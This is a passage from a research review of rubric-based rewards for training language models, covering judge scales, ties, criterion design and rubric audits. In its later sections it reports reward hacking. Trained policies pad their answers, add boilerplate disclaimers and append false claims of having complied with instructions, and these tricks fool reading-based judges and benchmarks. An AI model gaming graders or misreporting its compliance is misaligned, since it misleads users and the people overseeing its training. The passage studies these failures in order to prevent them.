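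A more capable judge doesn't necessarily use more of the scale. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) compared two judges, Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite, on descriptions from a task with a known reward. Flash was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than Flash-Lite at ranking the descriptions, but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring them. Flash's scores clustered at the ends of the scale, with 274 zeros and 731 nines, and half the pairs tied. When it ranked a group directly, only 2.7% of pairs tied. Ranking therefore recovers information that is lost in the scores, although it also forces a difference between equally good answers.

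Yes/no criteria also hide information. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, models each verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. If the cutoff is 5, hidden scores of 6 and 9 both become "yes", and stretching the hidden scale away from the cutoff changes neither verdict. Using outputs on mathematics and science problems, Cole constructed 14 such stretches and could detect all of them from three-level grades but none from pass/fail verdicts. Cole recommends having the judge mark each criterion as fully, partly or not met, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The statistical model behind the argument fitted those problems approximately but failed on HealthBench. The result concerns only what can be learned from the scores, as Cole did not compare trained policies.

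The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes reducing a judge's three grades to two. Strong models agreed less with each other and with human experts about "partially satisfied" than about the other grades. The developers therefore converted every partial verdict to a yes or a no, depending on the type of criterion, and they credit the change with faster training.

The two recommendations conflict only if the middle grade is equally reliable for every criterion. For "States the maximum daily dose", a third grade would mostly add noise, because an answer can hardly meet that criterion halfway. A middle grade is more useful for "Explains where the uncertainty comes from", since an answer that half explains it should score higher than one that doesn't try. A developer can check how well judges agree on the middle grade for each criterion and keep it where they agree.

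### Why errors among the best answers matter most

As training succeeds, more of the policy's answers land near the top of the scale, and a judge that could separate bad answers from decent ones must now separate good from excellent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out how much this matters. They start from a common training objective, which maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. A constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

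$$\pi_r(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response and $r$ the reward. Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so the highest-scoring responses gain the most.

Now let a response's true quality be its percentile among the starting model's responses, from 0 to 1, and let $q(u)$ be the true quality of a response that the judge scores at $u$. The derivation assumes that the judge can put responses in the wrong order but leaves the overall spread of scores unchanged. The trained policy's expected true quality is then a weighted average of $q(u)$:

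$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,q(u)\,du \quad\text{with}\quad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

The weight $w(u)$ grows exponentially with the judge's score. With $\beta = 0.1$, responses scored in the top tenth carry 63% of the weight, and those in the bottom tenth carry less than 0.01%.

The same expression gives the trained policy's win rate against the starting model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the win rate is 90.0% with a perfect judge. It falls only to 89.8% if the judge ranks the worse half of the responses backwards, because the policy rarely produces those responses after training. It falls to 59.5% if the judge ranks the better half backwards.

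Ties among the best responses do less damage than reversed rankings. Training multiplies the probabilities of two tied responses by the same factor, so it can't change which of them is more likely. If the best fifth of responses all get full marks, even a very strongly optimised policy chooses among them as the starting model would, and its responses average the 90th percentile. If that fifth were ranked backwards, optimisation would push the policy towards the worst of them, at the 80th percentile. In practice, though, a judge's irrelevant preference for a phrase can break the tie.

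The theory treats the score as depending only on quality, but real judges also respond to features such as length. It also relies on a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which some rubric runs, including those of Liu and colleagues, don't have. The general point should hold despite both simplifications, since any method that favours high scores will end up relying on the judge's opinion of high-scoring answers.

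Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone. Rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's own preference on 66.2% of answer pairs from a weak model, but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so the lower figure may mostly reflect ties, and it doesn't show that the rubrics usually gave the worse answer a higher score.

To distinguish between strong answers, the researchers scored a pool of them and had GPT-4.1 write criteria based on the differences between the top two. In one medical case, two answers tied until a new criterion required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them mentioned. Repeating this with strong answers from several models raised agreement on the harder pairs to 47.9%.

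Training on the refined rubrics also produced better policies. Qwen3-8B-Base, trained with GRPO on the original rubrics, had a 21.7% win rate on health prompts against Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model. With the refined rubrics, the win rate was 34.4%. On finance prompts, the rates were 37.2% with the original rubrics and 49.6% with the refined ones. In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined, while the refined rubrics delayed the decline. Refining rubrics on a single pair of weaker answers did not improve the HealthBench score (0.291, against 0.300 with the original rubrics), which fits the theory that separating mediocre answers isn't enough.

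GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so those gains partly measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench is a more independent check because physicians wrote its criteria, and the score there rose from 0.300 to 0.351. The refinement also changed what the rubrics covered, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ties. The rubrics built from one model's answers were the best at predicting preferences between strong answers, with 49.2% accuracy, but they trained slightly weaker policies than the rubrics built from a more varied set.

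### Training with a rating, a reference or a rubric

For the best-known comparison of formats, in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |
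| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

In all four runs, the judge gave a single rating from 1 to 10, so these results don't show that checklists beat Likert ratings. The runs differed in the information the judge had when choosing the number. A reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that reference into criteria added another 4.2. It therefore helps to tell the judge what a good answer to each particular question contains.

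Another result supports this reading. A reward that summed four generic yes/no criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than rewards with criteria written for each question, so the checklist format didn't make up for the missing content. When the criteria were question-specific, a single rating did better overall than a weighted sum, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as brittle. In a separate test, removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so a developer who asks for one rating may lose little by giving up the weights.

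The prompts also differed in small ways that nobody tested. The plain version labelled 1 "very poor" and 10 "excellent", while the rubric version labelled neither end. The sample output contained an 8 in the plain version and a 7 in the rubric version, and a judge might give scores closer to the number in the sample.

The advantage of a rubric over a plain rating also varied with the judge. In another set of training runs, it was 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.1 with a 14-billion one, 0.8 with a 32-billion one and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The advantage was largest with the weakest judge, as expected if criteria supply knowledge that a small judge lacks, but the pattern is too irregular to predict the advantage with a new judge.

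The format matters less on questions with checkable answers. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B on about 10,000 science and general reasoning questions. The model averaged 52.3% across 12 benchmarks with a simple check of the final answer, 52.7% with a rating against a reference answer, and 53.7% with a summed rubric. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 42.9%, 43.4% and 43.6%, respectively.

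These benchmarks mostly test for correct answers, so a policy can't score well on them by resembling a rubric. The one-point gain is therefore a more trustworthy kind of evidence than the gains on HealthBench, but it is small and comes from the best checkpoint of each run. The rubric reward also gave full marks to any answer that met all the factual criteria, even if it skipped steps that the rubric expected. This rule reduces the pressure to copy one reference solution, but it also means the reward can't rank one factually complete answer above another.

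### True or false, or 0 to 10, for each criterion

None of those comparisons changes only the number of points. Zhang, Li and colleagues come closest. Their judges assessed each criterion separately, either as true or false or from 0 to 10, with the criteria, weights and training settings held fixed. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with two judges in both medicine and science. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the results on two test sets per subject, which gives 16 comparisons.

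The finer scale did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons. If the formats were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time, even if the comparisons were independent, which they aren't. The finer scale did better in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only three of eight with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size, it did better on three of four test sets, though those figures are the highest scores from any checkpoint.

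The finer scale reduced ties in all eight training settings, which might explain its advantage with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. But that judge was less accurate on the 0–10 scale in all four of its settings, measured against a consensus of three stronger models. The weaker judge was more accurate on that scale in three of its four settings, yet the policies trained with it gained less. This is the main evidence for the claim in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that better judgments don't always produce better policies.

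The accuracy scores for the two formats are only loosely comparable, because a rating one point from the consensus counts as 90% right, while a true/false verdict can earn no partial credit. The formats also have different targets, a majority vote for true/false and an average for ratings. Partial credit also helps ratings in the stability tests, where they came out ahead in seven of eight settings, because a one-point shift lowers the score much less than a flipped verdict does.

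Other results from the same study suggest that ties alone can't explain how well training goes. When GPT-OSS-20B gave medical verdicts for Qwen3-1.7B without writing any explanation, the share of tied pairs rose from 35% to 69%, and 39% of groups had no differences at all. The resulting policies still scored as well as those trained on verdicts with explanations, at 0.262 against 0.261 on HealthBench and 0.323 against 0.321 on the other medical test. The remaining differences may have been the reliable ones, or the runs may have had more signal than these small policies could use.

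Ties did more harm when the judge assessed the whole checklist in one call. With the weaker judge on science questions, using a single call raised the share of tied pairs from 26% to 64% for Qwen3-1.7B, and the model's scores fell on both science tests, from 0.558 to 0.547 and from 0.516 to 0.494. A single call did better in only six of the 16 comparisons. It also made the weaker judge more likely to accept items, especially those early and midway through the list, so the tie rate wasn't the only thing that changed.

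The order of the judge's output also mattered, and giving the verdict before the explanation led to the best or joint-best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. Developers should therefore fix the output order and the number of criteria per call before comparing scales, or the effects of these choices may hide the difference between scales.

### Fractional ratings and confident judges

A developer can also get more than five values out of a 5-point scale. Before a language model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible digit. The usual method keeps only the digit that the model writes. The soft-Likert reward in *Judging the Judges* uses the whole distribution. If $p(k)$ is the probability of rating $k$ on a scale with $L$ points, the expected rating is

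$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{L} k\,p(k)$$

If a judge assigns 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5 for one answer, the expected rating is 4.4. If it assigns 90% and 10% for another answer, the expected rating is 4.1. The judge would normally output a 4 for both, so the expected rating separates answers that would otherwise tie. But it doesn't show whether a 4.4 means that the answer falls between the two anchors or that the judge is uncertain which anchor applies.

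To combine several judges, Liu and colleagues give more weight to those whose probabilities are concentrated on one rating. Judge $j$ gets the confidence $c_j = 1/(1+\mathrm{Var}_j)$, where $\mathrm{Var}_j$ is the variance of its distribution, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}$$

The judge with an expected rating of 4.4 has a confidence of 0.81. Another judge is evenly split between 2 and 4, with an expected rating of 3 and a confidence of 0.5. The average weighted by confidence is 3.86, compared with 3.7 for a plain average. Dividing the weighted average by 5 gives a reward of 0.77.

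The experiment used GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 as judges, Qwen3-4B-Base as the policy and HealthBench as the test. The judges read a checklist and gave one rating. The policy scored 0.339 when trained on ordinary ratings from GPT-4o-mini alone and 0.338 when trained on those from DeepSeek-V3.1 alone. It scored 0.330 with the soft-Likert combination, so finer scores and a second judge brought no gain by themselves.

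The score rose to 0.364 when the researchers also ignored responses on which the judges differed by more than 1.2 points out of 5. The training code gave each of these responses the mean reward of the others in its group, which made its advantage zero. In later runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, this filter removed a quarter of the responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of them. The filter therefore mainly corrected for one lenient judge, removing the inflated scores that *Chasing the Tail* identifies as the most harmful.

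With the filter in place, fractional ratings did much better than whole ones, at 0.364 against 0.295. That gap is hard to interpret, partly because the training settings list a 5-point scale for fractional ratings and a 10-point scale for whole ones, so the number of points may also have changed. Small changes in the filter also had large effects. On half of HealthBench, thresholds of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 led to scores of 0.235, 0.365 and 0.337. The reported error margins for HealthBench cover the choice of prompts but not the randomness of training, so repeated runs might show a smaller benefit.

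GPT-4o-mini was a training judge and also graded the HealthBench answers. When GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regraded them, the filtered soft-Likert policy still came first, at 35.5% against 33.2% for the best policy trained with one judge. The ranking doesn't seem to depend on using GPT-4o-mini for both training and grading.

Fractional ratings have a drawback that these experiments didn't measure. A preference too weak to raise an answer's rating from 4 to 5 can still raise it from 4.38 to 4.41, so fractional ratings lose whatever protection a coarse scale might offer against the kind of transfer that Kim and Choi found.

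### How labels and numbers change a rating

Survey researchers have found that the numbers on a scale can change how people interpret its words. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knäuper and colleagues (1991) asked German adults how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The points were numbered from 0 to 10 for some respondents and from −5 to +5 for others. On the 0 to 10 scale, 34% chose one of the six lowest points, compared with only 13% on the −5 to +5 scale. The researchers concluded that people took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of success when it was paired with 0 and outright failure when it was paired with −5.

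Subtracting 5 from every score after the judge has given it changes nothing in GRPO, but printing the lower numbers in the judge's prompt might change which point on the scale the judge picks, and later arithmetic can't undo that.

Industrial psychologists tried to make ratings less dependent on such readings by describing behaviour at each point on the scale. Smith and Kendall (1963), in *Retranslation of Expectations*, developed the method with nurses. Experienced staff named the qualities to rate and wrote examples of good, middling and poor behaviour for each. A second group sorted the shuffled examples back under the qualities, and examples sorted under different qualities were dropped. Raters then placed each remaining example on the scale, and those they agreed about became the anchors. These behaviourally anchored rating scales took a lot of work to build, but Landy and Farr (1980),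 in *Performance Rating*, reviewed years of comparisons and found that the format of a scale made little difference to the quality of the ratings.

Some of this may not carry over to model judges. Schwarz's respondents were rating their own lives, so pride may have affected their answers, while a judge rates someone else's text. A model learns what a 4 means from the reviews, marks and ratings in its training data, so it could react to the numbers more strongly than people do, less strongly or in another direction. Testing the judge before training, for instance by reversing the scale, would show which.

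Training also differs from staff appraisal because a policy does something close to producing thousands of variants of a response and keeping whichever is rated highest, which a nurse doesn't do with a shift. A specific anchor makes a judge more consistent, but it also gives the policy a specific behaviour to reproduce, such as the disclaimer that satisfied "explicitly acknowledges uncertainty". Anchors that help human raters agree could therefore still make a poor reward.

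No published experiment appears to have changed only the score anchors of a training reward and compared the resulting policies. The closest is a small test in which Liu and colleagues trained one policy with a 5-point soft-Likert reward and another with a 7-point one. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the 5-point policy scored 0.263 and the 7-point policy scored 0.254. The untrained model scored 0.266, so neither run produced a gain that the scale could have affected.

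The missing experiment would be simple. A developer could keep the judge, the prompts and the five-point scale fixed, and train one set of policies with anchors from "very poor" to "excellent" and another with anchors that describe the behaviour at each point. Each version would need several runs, given how far scores moved with a slight change in the disagreement filter. The final test would need to use neither set of anchors, because policies would have an advantage on the scale they were trained with.

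## Writing the criteria: what gets rewarded and what goes unpenalised

On any rating scale, the reward can only reflect what the criteria describe, and most criteria are presence-based, meaning they reward an answer for containing something, such as a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. An absence-based criterion rewards an answer for being free of something, such as an invented statistic. For a question about a medicine, a developer can list the facts, warnings and advice that should appear, but nobody can list every way the answer might be misleading, padded, overconfident or subtly false.

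Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria, which an automated pipeline had written for 500 of their prompts, as presence-based or absence-based. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. The imbalance was smaller in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, but presence-based criteria still carried 76.1% of the weight and absence-based ones 22.5%.

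### Why extra content pays

Suppose an answer gains one more sentence. With probability $p$, the sentence meets a criterion of weight $w$ that the answer had not met before. With probability $q$, it contains a fault that costs $v$. Before division by the rubric's total weight, the score changes on average by

$$\Delta = p\,w - q\,v$$

If no criterion covers the fault, $v$ is zero, and a judge that applies the rubric faithfully can't lower the score, however likely the sentence is to be false. A sentence that meets a criterion one time in ten and is false half the time raises the expected score if $v$ is less than a fifth of $w$. A single broad criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" only partly fixes this, because an answer can fail it only once, and false statements after the first don't lower the score any further.

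Some ways of writing rubrics add to the imbalance. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare a strong model's answer with the policy's answer and write many of the criteria from what the policy's answer lacks. The comparison mostly yields presence-based criteria, because anything an answer lacks is something to add. By one measure it still works well, as the trained policy scored 76.5 on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, compared with 71.1 when the rubric writer saw only the strong model's answer.

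The same researchers also trained a shopping assistant, and their results suggest a simple countermeasure. Criteria written for each question raised the share of replies that met an editorial standard to 65.0%, from 38.7% with only program-checked rewards. They also had side effects, including duplicate recommendations and invented IDs. Adding the same criteria on safety, factuality and formatting to every question largely removed those faults and left the share at 63.4%. The benchmark is private and has only 200 conversations, but the result comes from trained policies, not just judges.

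Rubrics can also lose prohibitions when they keep only the criteria that separate current answers. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a rubric-writing model with a reward for telling preferred answers from rejected ones. On instruction-following prompts, the share of hard rules in its rubrics fell from 66.1% to 52.5%. Generic qualities, such as accuracy, replaced some explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish.

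A rule that every answer already follows contributes nothing to a group-relative advantage, but removing it leaves nothing to penalise the policy if it later stops following the rule. This risk did not show up in Liu and Wang's policies, which averaged 57.4 across their benchmarks with the altered rubric writer and 56.6 with the original.

### What a policy learned from presence-heavy rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues examined what such rubrics do when the judge is good, using a medical policy they had trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two training judges. Three frontier models compared its answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, the two verdicts conflicted 312 times, and in 304 of those cases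 the verdict with the rubric favoured the trained model.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall.

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
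| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Completeness was the only dimension that improved, and it is the one closest to what presence-based criteria measure. The share of criteria the answers satisfied changed in a similar way.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Satisfied before | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
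| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| All presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Correctness of what is said | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Something to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| All absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Apart from style, the presence-based gains were largest for the criteria that were easiest to meet. One sentence about seeing a doctor can meet a disclaimer criterion on almost any question, and naming a topic is easier than stating the right fact about it. Disclaimers more than doubled, yet the safety rating fell slightly. This resembles the habit of the hypothetical medical assistant, although the figures only count satisfied criteria and don't show how many of the new disclaimers were boilerplate.

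The answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. Mahmoud and colleagues studied how length, errors and rubric scores moved together by comparing answers to the same prompt at different points in training. Pooling all the prompts would have hidden the relationship, because hard prompts produce both low rubric scores and many errors. Within a prompt, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting absence-based criteria had no detectable relationship with length.

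These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the weight on presence caused the decline. Testing that would require training on reweighted rubrics or on rubrics with added prohibitions, which they leave to later work. They trained each configuration only once, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The direction is probably not a fluke of one run, since the judges preferred the original model in all four main runs, which covered medicine and science with a weak and a strong training judge. The trained model came closest to parity in the science run with the strong judge, where it won 37.6% of the comparisons.

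All the evaluators were also language models. A check against medical and science experts covered only verdicts on single criteria, so it doesn't show that physicians would share the panel's overall preference.

### Whether a taste for brevity explains the reversal

The judges without the rubric still had detailed instructions, and several of these favour short answers. Conciseness was one of the five dimensions, and the middle anchor for relevance mentions padding. The score for factual correctness depends on the number of errors, with a 7 for none, a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. An answer three times as long can therefore score lower even if the same proportion of its claims is true. Mahmoud and colleagues also told the judges to put a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

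The average change across the five dimensions gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. It is −0.79 with all five, −0.26 without conciseness, and +0.02 without conciseness or relevance. The judges chose their overall rating freely, so no formula connects it to the dimensions. Results from the same checkpoints on HealthBench prompts provide some support, as answers there grew 1.7-fold instead of 2.8-fold and the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

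Answers that satisfied more presence-based criteria contained more false claims, but there was almost no correlation (−0.008) between the number of these criteria satisfied and the share of claims that were false. The policy therefore seems to have made more errors mostly by making more claims.

Length can't fully explain the lower ratings, though. The science policy trained with the weak judge wrote answers 2.4 times as long as before, and its overall rating fell by 1.65 points. The medical policy trained with the strong judge wrote answers 2.8 times as long, but its rating fell by only about one point. The subject area or the quality of the added text may also have affected the ratings.

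The judges' preference for brevity, partly written into their instructions, probably explains much of the size of the reversal. The reversal is still not an artefact, because if the developer wants answers that a worried patient can read, brevity is part of what the rubric should have measured. A patient who might act on any false claim is also worse off with four of them than with one, whatever share of the answer's claims they make up. But the two headline percentages make the judges' preference for the original look like stronger evidence of worse medical advice than it is. Repeating the comparison on pairs of similar length, without the conciseness rating or the instruction about long lists, would show how much of the preference remains. Having physicians rate a sample would be better still.

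### A criterion that a stock disclaimer cannot meet

The developer's anchor, "explicitly acknowledges uncertainty", rewards a response only for mentioning uncertainty. A better general criterion would be "identifies which claims the evidence leaves open and why, and states settled claims without hedging". The sentence "Medical knowledge is uncertain and I may be wrong" fails this criterion on every question because it doesn't identify an open claim. On the question about antibiotics, it also hedges a settled claim.

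The drawback is that the judge must now identify which medical claims are settled. The developer can avoid this by writing a separate criterion for each question and stating the settled claims in it.

| Criterion | Does the stock disclaimer pass? | What the judge must know |
|---|---|---|
| "Explicitly acknowledges uncertainty" | Yes, on every question | Only what the answer contains |
| "Identifies which claims the evidence leaves open and why, and states settled claims without hedging" | No | Which medical claims are settled |
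| For the herbal remedy: "Says that its effect is uncertain because the trials are few and small" | No | Only what the answer contains |
| For antibiotics: "Says that they do not kill viruses, without hedging. A general disclaimer counts as hedging." | No | Only what the answer contains |

*QUBRIC*, by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, provides the closest evidence on how much this reduces judge agreement. It distinguishes criteria that contain the knowledge needed for grading from criteria that rely on the judge to supply it. In its example, a judge can easily check whether an answer attributes the expansion of freezing water to hydrogen bonding, but must know the science to check whether the answer gives a "scientifically accurate explanation".

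The researchers compared four judges with a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.72 for criteria that contained the knowledge and 0.61 for those that didn't. The general version of the uncertainty criterion would probably reduce agreement somewhat for the same reason, while the question-specific versions should reduce it less.

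The gap of 0.11 is a rough estimate of that loss. Only 59 of the 5,386 cases involved criteria that relied on the judge to supply the knowledge, so a single judge's kappa could be off by about 0.1. All four judges had lower kappas on those cases, but they graded the same 59 against the same reference, so their results aren't independent. The two groups also contained different criteria rather than two versions of the same ones.

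These results suggest another reason why presence-based criteria dominate. A developer who prefers criteria that judges agree on will tend to keep "says that antibiotics do not kill viruses" and drop "contains no medically incorrect statements", because judges need to know medicine to apply the second. Selecting criteria for agreement alone can therefore make a rubric more reliable but less complete.

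Question-specific criteria also have drawbacks. Writing them requires knowing the evidence for each question, and a model that generates them automatically may produce criteria that require the wrong thing. In one case from *QUBRIC*, a rewriting model turned a vague question about safe testosterone levels into a request for the upper limit in a named guideline. The criteria then required the exact figure and its attribution, and all four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. When the rewriting model instead described an athlete's test result and asked for an assessment, 10 of the 13 criteria distinguished between the answers.

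A policy could also replace the old stock sentence with a new one, such as "the trials are few and small", and add it to every answer about a remedy. No wording of a single criterion can prevent this, but the training questions can if they include remedies with strong evidence and a criterion penalises the sentence there as false. The sentence then raises the reward in some groups and lowers it in others, so a policy does well in both only if it distinguishes the two kinds of question.

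Small choices of wording also affect what gets rewarded. In the grading instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues gave their judges, a criterion with several requirements counts as met only if the answer meets all of them. But when a criterion lists examples after "such as", "for example" or "including", the answer needs only one of them. "Mentions risks, including bleeding and liver damage" would give full credit to an answer that mentions only bleeding. A developer who wants both should write two criteria. Splitting them also helps because judges often credit a compound criterion when an answer meets only part of it.

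### Answers that claim to comply

A policy can also fill its answers with statements about the answers themselves. Liu and Wang trained eight policies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using four rewards and two training methods. For six of them, they counted how often the answers included claims of having followed the user's instructions. Each of the six gave 541 answers on IFEval and 1,200 on MulDimIF, two benchmarks of constraints that a program can check, such as word limits and capitalisation.

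The table shows the original model and the four policies trained with GRPO. Rubric-ARM and Rubric-RM are reward models that write a rubric and compare two answers by reading them. ReVeR is Liu and Wang's method and appears in two versions, which use different rubric writers.

| Policy | IFEval answers that end by claiming compliance | MulDimIF answers with such a claim | Capitalisation constraints failed |
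|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 14 | 4% |
| Rubric-ARM reward | 56 | 228 | 63% |
| Rubric-RM reward | 1 | 47 | 34% |
| ReVeR, original rubric writer | 2 | 20 | 7% |
| ReVeR, further-trained rubric writer | 2 | 25 | 4% |

Only the Rubric-ARM policy claimed compliance this often, and Liu and Wang trained each policy once, so the table can't show how common the behaviour is. The Rubric-RM policy failed a third of the capitalisation constraints but rarely claimed to have met them, so breaking constraints and claiming to have kept them don't always occur together.

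The added text seems to have caused many of the Rubric-ARM policy's failures. Under IFEval's strict scoring, the policy met all the constraints on 63.4% of prompts, down from 72.1% before training. Under loose scoring, which also tests each answer without its first line, last line and emphasis marks, the policy scored 75.4% and the original model 74.5%, so the body of the answers apparently stayed about as compliant as before. A heading or closing statement can easily break a constraint that the rest of the answer keeps, such as writing everything in lower case.

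A developer relying on model comparisons would have seen a success, because the same policy rose from 52.9 to 62.0 on Arena-Hard. The gain shrank to 2.5 points when the scoring controlled for style. This resembles the CHERRL result, in which a self-praising policy beat its cleanly trained counterpart on Arena-Hard, although here nobody deliberately planted a preference for self-assessment.

An answer's claim that it meets a constraint can only influence a judge that relies on reading. In one of Liu and Wang's examples, the user wants the letter p to appear at least 15 times. One answer has 16 and the other has 13. ReVeR's judge counted them with a short program and chose the right answer in all six runs. The Rubric-ARM judge, with essentially the same criterion, chose the wrong one in all six comparisons. When a program can check a constraint, better wording can't replace running it.

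ReVeR also stops good style from making up for a broken constraint. Its judge marks each hard rule as 0 or 1 and grades each remaining quality, called a principle, from 0 to 100. If an answer meets $N$ hard rules and its average grade on the principles is $m$, its reward is

$$S = N + \frac{m}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so an answer that meets three hard rules scores higher than one that meets two, even if the latter is better written. Both ReVeR policies improved to 76.0% on IFEval's strict scoring. Because ReVeR differs from the other rewards in its rubrics, its judge and its formula, we can't attribute the improvement to any one of them.

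### Auditing criteria as measuring instruments

Developers can look for such gaps before training. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge and rubric together as a measuring instrument specified by the rubric, so one judge with two rubrics counts as two instruments. With a vague rubric such as "helpful, factual and clear", a judge may score a fluent answer highly even if it invents a 60-day return period for a shop that allows 30 days. Roy and colleagues try to fix the rubric so that the same judge catches the error.

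The audit examines four properties of reusable rubrics, which apply the same criteria to many prompts. Structural adequacy concerns the text of each criterion, for example whether it measures one thing and whether a judge can assess it from the available material. Reliability means that scores stay stable across judges, repeated runs and paraphrases. Preference fit means that the criteria apply to the prompts and help a judge predict which answer people preferred. Adversarial robustness means that an answer can't easily score well while violating a criterion's intent.

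In the robustness test, one model reads a criterion and writes answers meant to exploit it. The judge scores these answers, and another model checks whether the high-scoring ones violate the criterion's intent. The result is the share of attempted exploits that score at least 7 out of 10 and that the checking model confirms as violations.

Roy and colleagues audited six methods of producing rubrics, and none did best on everything. Agreement between judges was a poor guide to robustness. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The two methods with the highest alphas, 0.58 and 0.56, had exploit rates of 33% and 52%. The method with the lowest alpha, 0.32, had the lowest exploit rate, 30%, but its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts on the dataset where Roy and colleagues checked applicability. A criterion such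 as "Explicitly acknowledges uncertainty" is easy both to agree on and to exploit.

To repair a criterion, Roy and colleagues give a model examples that the judge scored wrongly and have it propose edits from a fixed list. These are three of the edits, applied here to the medical assistant's criterion:

- An applicability gate limits when the criterion counts: "Apply only if the question involves a claim that the evidence leaves open."
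- A do-not-reward clause rules out a known shortcut: "Give no credit for a general statement that medicine is uncertain."
- A score cap sets a maximum when a serious fault is present: "Give at most 3 out of 10 if the answer invents a study."

The list also includes splitting a criterion into parts and replacing abstract wording with something observable. An edited criterion can have at most 150 words, one gate and two clauses against gaming. Roy and colleagues accept an edit only if it lowers the exploit rate on development data without reducing reliability by more than a set tolerance.

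| Version of the rubric | Exploits scored high | Agreement (alpha) | Accuracy at predicting human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 46.4% | 0.531 | 65.0% |
| Repaired, with no loss of agreement allowed on development data | 36.0% | 0.519 | 64.9% |
| Repaired for robustness alone | 29.9% | 0.488 | 64.8% |

In the version that protects agreement, the exploit rate fell on all four preference datasets, and the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers changed little. Specific criteria were part of the original problem because they gave the attacking model a precise target. Vaguer criteria would have removed that target, but also the information the criteria contained. The repairs kept the detail and closed particular loopholes.

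According to the checking model, more than a third of the exploits still succeeded after the repairs that protected agreement. Three people reviewed a sample of the exploits this model had confirmed, and their majority verdict agreed with the model in 72.7% of cases. If that precision holds both before and after repair, the corrected success rate fell from about 34% to 26%, not counting exploits the model missed. The repaired sets also had 18 criteria instead of 20, so some of the improvement may come from which criteria remained. Long criteria may also work poorly with weak judges. Qwen3-32B predicted preferences less well with another version of the *PReMISE* rubrics than with no rubric.

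These results concern only judges, since Roy and colleagues did not train a policy on either version. A policy in training could be more or less dangerous than their attacking model. It usually can't read the criteria, but it gets thousands of scored attempts and can find shortcuts that nobody would think to write down.

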